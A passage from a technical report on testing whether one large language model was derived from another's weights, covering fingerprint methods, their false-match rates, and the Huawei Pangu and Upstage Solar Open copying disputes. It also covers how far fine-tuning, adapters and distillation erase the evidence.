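Zhang and Goldstein's MDIR has a less secure basis for its p-values, which it calculates from rotations of the token embeddings. Reordering a model's units doesn't affect how Adam trains it, but rotating the model does, because Adam adjusts each coordinate separately. Rotated copies of a model are therefore not exactly exchangeable, and support for MDIR's false-positive rate has to come more from experiments. Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a rotation by fitting one model's matrix to the other's, but found that this would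 align independent models too.

*TokenPrint* describes itself as calibrated in a different sense, meaning that it reports typical similarity scores for 32 models whose relationships are documented. To compute a score, it gives each model 250 short prompts, such as the beginning of a factual sentence, and records the 20 tokens ranked highest near the model's final layer. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens that two models share by the number that appear in either list. Two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30 ≈ 0.33. A corrected score subtracts the overlap between lists for different prompts, which comes largely from shared vocabulary.

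| How the two models are related | Average overlap | Corrected overlap | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data, but sharing no weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Different sizes from one lineage group | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| None on record | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

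Pairs of models that share training data but no weights score higher than pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base. Each group has only three pairs, so the exact gap means little, but other models show the same pattern. RWKV-4-Pile and Pythia have entirely different architectures and come from different organizations, but they trained on the same text collection. Their final outputs have a corrected overlap of 0.43, compared with 0.15 for undocumented pairs. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

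A developer who trained a model honestly on popular public text could therefore look more suspicious than one who copied weights. *TokenPrint* sets no threshold for individual pairs because the groups overlap. Its permutation test checks whether models in the same lineage group are more alike on average, so the result, p < 0.0001, is not an error rate for an accusation against one developer.

The method does better as a search tool. It ranked the true base among the top two of 33 candidates for all five DeepSeek-R1 distillations, but first for only one of them. When the researchers removed the true base from the list, a relative from the same developer came first every time. Some model always comes first, and the paper offers no tested rule for deciding when that model is too weak a match.

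Other output-based tests do report significance levels. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect is significantly more similar to the alleged parent than to each of several control models. They use a stricter significance level to account for the number of comparisons, which limits false findings that the alleged parent is closer than the controls. But the alleged parent can be closer without sharing any weights with the suspect, if the two share training data that the controls lack.

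Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, control the opposite error, missing a true ancestor. Their method repeatedly tests whether one candidate is unusually close to the suspect, moves it to a list of possible ancestors, and continues until no remaining candidate stands out. They prove that, with enough prompts, the list will contain every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In an experiment with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. This suits an inspector who wants a short list for closer examination. But the theorem doesn't limit false matches, so an unrelated model trained on the same data could still end up on the list.

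## What happened when weight comparisons were used in public disputes?

The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Zhang and Goldstein include some estimate of how often unrelated models would look alike. The people who accused Huawei in 2025 and the Korean company Upstage in 2026 of copying used much simpler similarity scores. In each dispute, both models' weights were public, so anyone could repeat the measurements, and people mostly argued about how to interpret the results.

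### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group called the Honest AGI Community claimed that Huawei had made it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) allege in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei used "upcycling". In upcycling, a developer turns a dense model into a mixture of experts, typically by copying its feed-forward layers into several experts, and then continues training.

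The fingerprint reduces each attention matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its weights. For each of the four matrix types (query, key, value and output), this gives a list with one number per layer. The method shifts and rescales each list to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, stretches the shorter list if the models differ in depth, and calculates the correlation between the two models' lists.

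Suppose one model's query matrices have standard deviations of 0.020, 0.022, 0.025 and 0.029 in four successive layers, and another's have 0.031, 0.032, 0.036 and 0.040. The second model's values are larger, but the correlation is 0.99 because both lists rise in a similar way. The test compares how the standard deviation changes from layer to layer, so the individual weights don't have to match.

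For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, Yoon and colleagues found correlations of 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, which average 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were also very similar, whereas those of Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, differed substantially.

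The group also looked at models with a documented parent. The curves of Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct almost coincided with those of Llama-3.1-70B, and the curves of two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B were close to their base model's. The most relevant example was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its attention curves still resembled the dense model's.

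These comparisons make the accusation worth investigating, but they don't give the probability of a false match. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927, while correlations within the Qwen family, whose models have a documented connection, ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Twelve models from a handful of developers are too few to show how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927.

The usual p-value for a correlation doesn't solve this problem. It assumes the points are independent and that unrelated lists have a correlation of zero on average. But neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, and the ordinary range of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests many models follow similar trends from the first layer to the last. For two models with 48 layers, the usual formula gives p ≈ 0.0003 for a correlation of 0.5, so even a typical pair in the group's comparison would look highly significant.

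One of the paper's arguments is circular. According to Huawei's documentation, Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that their fingerprint can survive training on that many tokens. But that conclusion follows only if Pangu descends from Qwen, which is the claim in dispute.

The fingerprint carries information about lineage. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of pairs in LeaFBench correctly. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it identified 99.2% of the related pairs. They also note that the benchmark lacks some kinds of derivation, including pruning and upscaling, and that the method produces no p-value. These figures therefore don't give an error rate for an upcycled model trained on trillions more tokens.

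A larger set of controls would help. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) reports a fingerprint that matches up two models' weights before comparing them. It correctly classified 60 derived and 90 unrelated pairs. If the 90 unrelated pairs were independent, finding no false matches would still be compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Pairs that share a model aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

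Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the company said it had trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch on its own Ascend hardware and had not continued the training of another provider's model. Zhang (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, quotes the company as acknowledging that some basic components used code from other open-source models, with the required copyright notices.

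Reusing code doesn't copy weights, so the notices are compatible with Huawei's account. Similar code and a similar architecture might raise a crude score like this one, but someone would have to show that they can raise it to 0.927. The reported statement did not explain the correlation. The accusers deleted their analysis from GitHub, but the deletion is not evidence for or against their measurements.

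A more detailed weight comparison would do more to settle the matter than further argument about the curves. Using MDIR, Zhang and Goldstein found an overwhelming match between Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and its dense parent, and the attention weights lined up without any reordering. They found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which have similar architectures but separate origins. Pangu's different tokenizer would not prevent such a comparison. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and listed it among those "of unclear origin", but they drew no conclusion about its parent in their discussion. The public evidence proves neither the accusation nor Huawei's denial.

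### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

Upstage presented Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 as its entry in a South Korean government competition to build domestic foundation models. Two days later, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the AI company Sionic AI, claimed that the model was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu. KoreaTechDesk reports that his main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalization gains.

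That sounds like a near-perfect match, but normalization gains are mostly positive numbers, and developers usually start them all at 1. Any two lists of positive numbers point in broadly the same direction. Take these two lists of four gains:

A = (1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9)

B = (0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2)

B is below 1 wherever A is above 1, and above 1 wherever A is below 1. But the products of matching entries add up to 3.92, and the squares in each list add up to 4.10, so the cosine similarity is still 3.92 / 4.10 ≈ 0.96.

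The Pearson correlation makes the same comparison after subtracting each list's average. The lists become (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2). The products now add up to −0.08 and the squares in each list to 0.10. The correlation is therefore −0.8, which shows that the high cosine came entirely from the shared average.

For two long, unrelated lists with the same average and the same spread, the expected result is approximately:

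cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + c²)

Here *c* is the standard deviation of the gains divided by their average. Ko's cosine of 0.968 requires *c* ≈ 0.18, so two unrelated models would reach it if their gains varied by about 18% around a common average. To use the figure as evidence, he would have needed to show that other unrelated models score clearly lower.

Upstage made essentially this objection. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that the company repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation and found that the patterns in Solar Open and other models did not match. This removes the support for Ko's claim but doesn't prove that Solar Open was developed independently. A developer can replace the gains and adjust the next matrices to compensate, so a copied model could also have gains that don't match the original's. Yoon and colleagues left normalization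 parameters out of their fingerprint for a similar reason: they considered them too easy to manipulate.

Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the gains made up only about 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was completely different. The first figure is about right. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 48 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 entries and 102.6 billion parameters. Each layer has two lists of gains, so the model has 48 × 2 × 4,096 = 393,216 gains, or 0.00038% of its parameters.

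The second figure doesn't follow from the first, because Ko's comparison covered only a tiny part of the model and gives no information about the rest. KoreaTechDesk describes 0.0004% as the share of parameters that matched, but the calculation fits the other description, the share of the model's parameters that are gains. Nearly 400,000 numbers would still be plenty for a lineage test if the comparison were sound.

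Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open has about 196,000 tokens and GLM about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. That is 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, compared with the more than 70% that he said was normal within a family. Measured against GLM's smaller vocabulary, the overlap is 53%. The low overlap is fair evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but much weaker evidence about the weights, since a developer can give an existing model a new tokenizer, as Zhang and Goldstein did with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

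The architectures have much in common. The *Solar Open Technical Report*, dated 5 January, acknowledges that Upstage compared its design with those of GLM-4.5 and several other models, and kept its expert configuration close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It also lists differences. For example, GLM-4.5 begins with some dense layers, while every layer in Solar Open uses experts. Borrowing a design is compatible with training from scratch, which Kim defined as not using another model's trained weights.

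On 2 January, Upstage showed its training records to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. The records included logs, checkpoints and loss curves that started high and fell during training. An untrained model that guesses evenly among 196,608 tokens has a loss of ln(196,608) ≈ 12.2, while a copied model that kept its vocabulary would start much lower. A high starting loss alone does not prove that a model was trained from scratch, because a copied model whose embeddings had been reset to zero, like that version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, would also begin by guessing evenly. The checkpoints are stronger evidence because an inspector can compare the earliest ones directly with GLM-4.5-Air.

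The resources Upstage declared were also sufficient for the claimed run. By the formula 6 · P · D, pretraining a model with 12 billion active parameters per token on 19.7 trillion tokens takes about 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP. Upstage says it had 480 Nvidia B200 chips and planned to finish in three months. Each chip would have had to average about 3.8×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly a sixth of its peak speed at 16-bit precision. This makes the account plausible but doesn't show that the run took place.

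Ko deleted his report and changed his argument. In a later post quoted by Asia Business Daily, he said that the two models' token embeddings had virtually the same distribution, but that this would be natural given their nearly identical structure and training code. He accused Upstage of using most of GLM's training code without saying so. Upstage replied that major developers don't publish their training code, so it could not have reused GLM's. It acknowledged using open-source code from Hugging Face for running the model, and it corrected the attribution in the licence.

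Ko's second argument undercuts his first, because if common design and training choices can produce matching distributions, a match is not evidence of copied weights. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, told KoreaTechDesk that cosine similarity alone can't establish plagiarism and called for "variance-based and distribution-level verification". For the same reason, such checks would be an improvement only if the inspector also measured how unrelated models of similar design score on them.

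Other specialists were unconvinced by the original accusation. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao, posted that Solar Open was not derived from GLM-4.5-Air. The science ministry planned an additional check before its first evaluation in January. Its criteria for originality were random starting weights and a fully traceable training process. *Dopamo's 4th Round* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that Upstage was still one of four companies in the competition in August. This is consistent with Upstage having passed the check, but it is not a finding about the weights.

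The accusation failed mainly because its central number had no proper baseline. The training records then gave positive support to Upstage's account. A low similarity score with a single suspected parent could not have done that, because Solar Open might have had a different parent.

### Miqu-70B and Llama3-V

Miqu-70B appeared online in January 2024 without an official announcement. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, admitted that it was a leaked early model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The independence test of Zhu and colleagues also linked it to Llama 2 70B. Because the test result matches Mensch's account, inspectors can use Miqu-70B and Llama 2 70B as a known positive pair when they evaluate other methods. Neither the Pangu nor the Solar Open dispute has produced such a pair.

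In another dispute in 2024, a GitHub post accused the makers of Llama3-V, a model that reads images, of copying a MiniCPM model. Zhang and Goldstein recount that the evidence included a test that asked for the modern equivalents of rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. The rarer the knowledge, the less likely an independent model is to answer correctly by chance. As with other tests of outputs, though, shared training data or distillation could also explain a match.

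None of these cases is known to have involved a function-preserving disguise. Yoon and colleagues accuse Huawei of misleading technical reporting, not of rewriting weights to defeat a test. One such rewrite would scale the query matrices by a different factor in each layer and change the keys to compensate. The outputs would stay the same, but both curves would change, because the method corrects only for a factor common to all layers. If Pangu does descend from Qwen2.5-14B, the close match between those curves suggests that Huawei did not do this. Even if the accusation were proven, it would therefore show only that the fingerprint can identify a derived model whose developer left the weights recognisable.

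## How much of the evidence does further training erase?

An inspector can often reverse a function-preserving transformation, but can't use algebra to reverse further training. How much evidence survives further training depends mainly on how far that training moves the weights.

### How far a weight can move

Most developers fine-tune with Adam or a close relative. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their usual size, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. The division cancels the gradient's scale, so a step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. (A burst of large gradients after a quiet spell can briefly make a step several times larger.)

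Suppose a developer runs 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, it moves by 0.01. If the directions are random, most steps cancel and the distance grows only with the square root of their number:

√1,000 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0003

A typical weight in a large language model has a magnitude of about 0.02, so the movement is half of that in the extreme case and about 1.6% of it in the random case.

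A long training run, unlike a short one, can move weights by more than their original size. Suppose a developer trains on another 500 billion tokens, with 4 million tokens per step and an average learning rate of 0.0001. Over those 125,000 steps, random steps alone would move a weight by about 0.035.

Measurements on descendants of Llama-2-7B are consistent with this. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the cosine similarity between each descendant's weights and the original's. If the cosine is *c*, the weights must have moved by at least √(1 − c²) times the norm of the original weights.

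| Descendant | Further training tokens | Cosine with Llama-2-7B | Least possible movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.9979 | 6% |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 | 5% |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9965 | 8% |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.9390 | 34% |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.5301 | 85% |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.5052 | 86% |

The weights of the first three models changed little, while those of the last two changed a great deal. Even so, a cosine of 0.5 is strong evidence of a relationship. Two unrelated random lists of 6.7 billion numbers would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, and Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured an average of 0.034 between real models from different families. This evidence of a relationship after heavy retraining is consistent with the earlier result that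 Zhu and colleagues' robust test still recognised Llemma after what they count as 750 billion further tokens.

Other signals fade faster. SeedPrint recognised CodeLlama only weakly, and HuRef's score varies widely between papers. *ATTNDIFF* gives CodeLlama a HuRef score of 0.511, while Tang and colleagues give it 0.0175. At the common threshold of 0.5, CodeLlama would count as a relative of Llama 2 in the first paper but not in the second. Tang and colleagues used rare tokens and the last two layers, and such choices presumably explain much of the gap.

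Erasing the evidence through further training takes a lot of compute. CodeLlama was trained from Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, about a quarter of the number Meta used to train Llama 2, and comparing the two models' weights directly still reveals the connection.

### Why singular values barely move

Many fingerprints use singular values instead of individual weights. Weyl's inequality limits how much training can change them. If W is the original matrix, E is the change, and σᵢ stands for the *i*-th largest singular value, then:

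|σᵢ(W + E) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(E)

When a matrix changes, none of its singular values can move by more than the largest singular value of the change. The earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Adding 0.1 to each of its two zeros is a change whose largest singular value is 0.1, so 3 and 1 can each move by at most 0.1. They become about 3.005 and 0.995.

The largest singular value of a large random *m* × *n* matrix is about *s* · (√*m* + √*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of its entries. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this is 128 · *s*, so a random change of 0.0003 per weight has a largest singular value of about 0.04. The original matrix, with weights of about 0.02, would have a largest singular value of at least 2.56, because training usually pushes the top values higher. The random change can therefore shift the largest singular values by no more than about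 1.6%.

The bound is much weaker if the changes are coordinated. If all the weights in the matrix rose by 0.01, the change would have a single nonzero singular value of 0.01 × 4,096 ≈ 41, and Weyl's inequality would rule out almost nothing. The bound is also of little use for the smallest singular values, which can be below 0.04 to begin with. So the arithmetic explains why spectra could survive fine-tuning, but we need measurements to know whether they do.

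In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared model weights before and after each stage of fine-tuning, across 12 series of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the weights' singular values before and after each stage always exceeded 0.9999.

Singular values are never negative, which raises their cosine, as it did for the normalization gains in the Solar Open dispute. But by the formula above, a cosine of 0.9999 allows a difference in shape of only about 1.4%. The cosine can't detect a change that multiplies all singular values by the same factor, and Qi and colleagues found that large updates included a nearly uniform scaling.

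They also tested whether fine-tuning needs to change the singular values. They split each update into a part that rescales the matrix's existing directions and a part that mixes those directions or adds new ones, then removed the first part. In 24 of the 25 cases where fine-tuning had clearly improved the model, its average score on five mathematics tests stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained heavily on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which lost 20.3 points.

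Most of what a model learns in fine-tuning therefore seems to be in the directions. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports the same contrast in attention matrices. The singular values moved by no more than 0.005, while the leading directions turned by 25 to 30 degrees and those with the smallest singular values by almost 90. But where neighbouring singular values are nearly equal, even a tiny change in the weights can produce such large angles.

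*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning hardly changed most spectra in the image models tested, but rescaled the singular values of ConvNeXt models pretrained with CLIP much more strongly.

### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and adapters

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference-training methods, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86%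 of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Part of this difference comes from rounding. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that moves by less than half that distance can round back to its old value. At a tenth of the learning rate in the earlier example, 1,000 random steps would move a weight by only 0.00003, so the file wouldn't show the training.

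Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This misses changes in very small weights, because bfloat16 can store values that are closer together than that. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored numbers are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in 12 models, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged in three models. When they raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning, most of the previously unchanged weights began to change too.

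An inspector who has the suspected parent model can use the identical numbers as evidence. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of normally distributed weights would agree exactly in about one bfloat16 entry in 1,000. Even the lowest figure, 0.6%, is several times higher, and across billions of weights such an excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. But this evidence is also the easiest to destroy, because a rotation changes nearly every stored number.

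The positions of the changed weights probably reveal more about the parent model than about the new data. *The Path Not Taken* compares five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, pairs of runs shared on average 58% of the positions that either had changed, compared with 43% expected by chance. This extra overlap disappeared after a function-preserving rotation of the starting model.

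Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave a different trace. The developer freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million. Once the developer merges the adapter into the weights, nearly every entry may change, so the share of changed weights is not very informative. But the difference between the parent's matrix and the child's has at most 16 singular values above rounding noise. By contrast, in four models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined after reinforcement learning, the differences had more than 99% of the maximum rank.

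An adapter's rank also limits how much it can change the spectrum. With rank 16, when the singular values are ranked by size, each new value must lie between the old values 16 places above and 16 places below it. A few can grow well beyond the old range, but the rest must stay close to the old spectrum's shape. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Shuttleworth and colleagues in which adapters did introduce new directions with large singular values.

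If neither the parent model nor the child has been disguised, an inspector can make a reasonable guess at the training procedure from the difference between their weights. A low-rank difference suggests an adapter, and a full-rank difference that leaves many weights unchanged suggests reinforcement learning at a low learning rate. The guess can easily be wrong if the developer combined several training stages.

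The sources disagree about the spectrum, though. *The Path Not Taken* reports that supervised fine-tuning distorts it and reinforcement learning preserves it. Qi and colleagues found no clear difference between the two methods in their models, and neither did *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025). *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning turns a model's internal features further than reinforcement learning does, but features depend on more than the singular values of the weights. An inspector therefore can't reliably infer the training method from the spectrum alone.

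### What happens to signs of training length

The power-law exponent α describes the upper end of a matrix's spectrum, so the same reasoning applies to it. Suppose α is 4 and fine-tuning changes each large singular value by up to 1.6%, the limit from the random example. The worst combinations of these changes could move the fitted α to about 3.5 or 4.7. The shifts would normally be far smaller, because a random change mostly rotates the singular vectors, as in the two-by-two example. Multiplying every singular value by the same factor doesn't affect α.

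A briefly fine-tuned model should therefore keep roughly the exponent that pretraining gave it. This is an inference from the bound and the stability of singular values, not from a before-and-after comparison of α. If it is right, a developer can't easily make a long pretraining run look short by adding a little ordinary fine-tuning, and an inspector can't expect to detect that fine-tuning from the exponent.

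A stable exponent is useful only if it carries information about training length. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) provides tentative evidence that spectra might. It compares how quickly the 64 largest singular values fall off in three base models, before any fine-tuning. Two had each been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and their average curves were almost identical despite differences in architecture, tokenizer and data. The paper warns that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining scale from other differences, and three models are too few to do so.

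Rounding damage is harder to predict. If a 4-bit format divides the range from −0.06 to 0.06 into 16 levels, the typical rounding error is about 0.0023, roughly seven times the 0.0003 that a weight moved in the random example. Most weights would still round to the same level after fine-tuning. But the damage also depends on a few unusually large weights and on how steeply the loss rises around the finished model, and Weyl's inequality doesn't limit either of these.

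Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the damage also depends on the learning-rate schedule, and fine-tuning has its own schedule. Under Ouyang and colleagues' law, adding one billion tokens to a run of 3.3 trillion should increase the damage by less than 0.02%. A clear change after such a short fine-tuning run would therefore suggest that the inspector's measurement reflected something other than training length.

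A long run of continued pretraining could change both signs much more, because it moves the weights so far. But a developer who used it to obscure the evidence would also increase the true amount of compute that the inspector is trying to estimate.

### Training aimed at the test

None of the changes above were attempts to defeat a test. Tang and colleagues also studied the case where a developer knows exactly how their fingerprint, TrFP, works and trains the model to avoid a match.

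For each of 200 probe texts, TrFP records how much each layer changes the residual stream relative to the stream's size, how that proportion differs from the previous layer's, and how far the stream has moved from its starting point. It subtracts the average over all texts, puts the three measurements on a common scale, and compares two models by the cosine similarity of the results. All three measurements depend only on lengths, so reordering the stream's dimensions doesn't affect them, and rotating the stream shouldn't either.

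On 56 models from seven families, TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average, and unrelated pairs scored 0.248. REEF, the method based on CKA, scored every unrelated pair above 0.5. TrFP gave all six Llama 2 descendants in the table, including Llemma, a similarity above 0.999.

The developer in the experiment did not know the inspector's probe texts, so trained against a substitute set. For both models tested, Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, similarity on the substitute texts fell towards −1, the lowest possible score, but similarity on the inspector's private texts stayed above 0.5 throughout. Training harder against the test soon stopped lowering similarity on the private texts but continued to damage the model, and Falcon3-7B's performance got much worse.

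*ATTNDIFF* describes a similar experiment with a different fingerprint. This one measures how the model's attention shifts between two sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". Each pair is a probe, and the developer knew some of the inspector's probes. When 12 of 60 pairs had leaked, similarity on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but it was 0.991 on a fresh set of 60 pairs. When 48 pairs had leaked, similarity was 0.917 on the leaked pairs and 0.988 on the fresh ones.

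Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was about 10% to 20% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. It was still lower than before any fine-tuning, so a developer might accept the increase.

These results are a good argument for secret probes, but they cover only two models in one paper and one pair of models in the other, with limited training. Tang and colleagues drew the private and substitute texts from different datasets, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer guesses the kind of text correctly. The similarity of 0.99 in *ATTNDIFF* is hard to interpret because the paper reports scores below 0.22 for unrelated model families, but unrelated pairs averaged 0.751 when Tang and colleagues ran the same method on their own collection.

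When the inspector keeps the probes secret, the developer can't check that they were chosen fairly, and a biased choice can fabricate a match, as it did with HuRef's tokens. One remedy is for the inspector to publish a cryptographic hash of the probes, a short code that fixes the texts without revealing them, before receiving the suspect model. Afterwards the inspector can disclose the texts for checking and use new ones next time. Replacing them is quick, since with *ATTNDIFF* 60 pairs take about five minutes on one graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model.

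### Rotation combined with heavy training

If a model has only been rotated, an inspector who can align its weights with the parent's can undo the rotation. Moderate fine-tuning should leave enough resemblance for that. Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested much heavier training. In their privacy system, CONJFORMER, the user fine-tunes a public model and applies a secret rotation before a server runs it. A server trying to recover the rotation faces much the same problem as an inspector.

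The strongest attack uses the product of the query and key matrices. If G is this product for one layer of the public model and Ĝ is the corresponding product in the rotated model, the server looks for the single rotation U that minimises the total mismatch over all layers:

Σ ‖Ĝ − U G Uᵀ‖²

The server then uses U to undo the rotation of the user's text and guess each token. After training at a deliberately high learning rate, the correct token was among the server's ten best guesses at most 1.3% of the time across three GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B.

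The training, not the rotation, erased much of the evidence. In the versions without rotation, directly comparing the trained token embeddings with the public ones put the right token in the top ten only 17% to 39% of the time. Embedding lengths, which a rotation can't change, identified nearly every token before fine-tuning but none of the tokens tested afterwards.

For some models, the remaining accuracy is above chance, though Yukhimchuk and colleagues call it near-random. For GPT-2 Medium, the right token was in the top 100 guesses 5.5% of the time, while random guessing from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would succeed 0.2% of the time. That accuracy is too low to read someone's text, but a lineage test only needs accuracy that is reliably above chance, and this might be enough. An inspector with the full model would also have the embeddings, which the server in this experiment never received.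 The study didn't include a lineage test, so it doesn't show that the models' ancestry had become undetectable.

It also does not measure how much general ability the models lost. On medical abstracts, the material used for fine-tuning, the rotatable models' perplexity was within about 1% of the ordinary models'. But the ordinary models had gone through the same high-learning-rate training, so the comparison measures the effect of the changed architecture, not of the training. For a developer who wants to pass off a copied model as a good new one, the lost ability could matter more than the compute.

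## Does distilling a model into a fresh network erase its history?

A fine-tuned model's weights are its parent's weights plus a change, even after another 500 billion tokens of training. Distillation into a fresh network breaks that link, because the student starts from new random weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs. What an inspector can learn about the teacher then depends on what those outputs contained.

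### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

In the most informative kind of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The usual measure of its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.10. It is zero only if both models give every token the same probability.

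In the other kind of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other text. Each position gives the student only the token the teacher picked, not how likely the alternatives were, so the student usually needs more examples. But this method works with any chatbot, while the first needs the teacher's weights or a service that reveals its token probabilities.

Developers also call a model "distilled" when it was already trained before distillation, as with DeepSeek's R1-Distill series. A lineage test should still match such a model to its original base, since only a student that started from random weights has no parent.

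### What a fresh student cannot inherit

A developer can change the order of a teacher's hidden units, their scale, or the coordinates of the residual stream without affecting the teacher's outputs, so a fresh student trained on those outputs learns nothing about any of them. Zhu and colleagues' exact test can't link the two models because it relies on the order of the hidden units.

The argument doesn't cover singular values, because most function-preserving changes don't alter them once the inspector has multiplied in the gains. But very different matrices can produce nearly the same outputs, and the student's matrices are trained from their own random start, with their own optimizer and number of tokens. A student with fewer or narrower layers doesn't have matrices of the same shape. The student's singular values should therefore mostly reflect its own training, and any sign of training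 length in them would come from the student's run, not the teacher's.

Zhu and colleagues' robust test matched new feed-forward layers to the old ones they were trained to imitate, but the rest of that model was unchanged. A student network that learns only from the teacher's final outputs is far less constrained.

A fresh student should also carry a faint trace of its own random seed, the kind SeedPrint detects. If the developer provides the starting weights, a match with the student would support the claim that training began from random numbers, but it would not show whose outputs the student learned from.

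Knowledge, phrasing and mistakes can pass to the student because they appear in the teacher's outputs. If a teacher gives the wrong year for a battle, a student trained on its answers will probably repeat the error. The harder cases are abilities that the teacher has but doesn't show, and traits in its outputs that no reader notices.

### Abilities that the teacher no longer shows

Developers sometimes try to remove an unwanted ability from a model by training it further, which researchers call unlearning. The usual methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. This quick recovery is evidence about what the model learned earlier. For example, a model that learns Korean unusually fast has probably learned it before.

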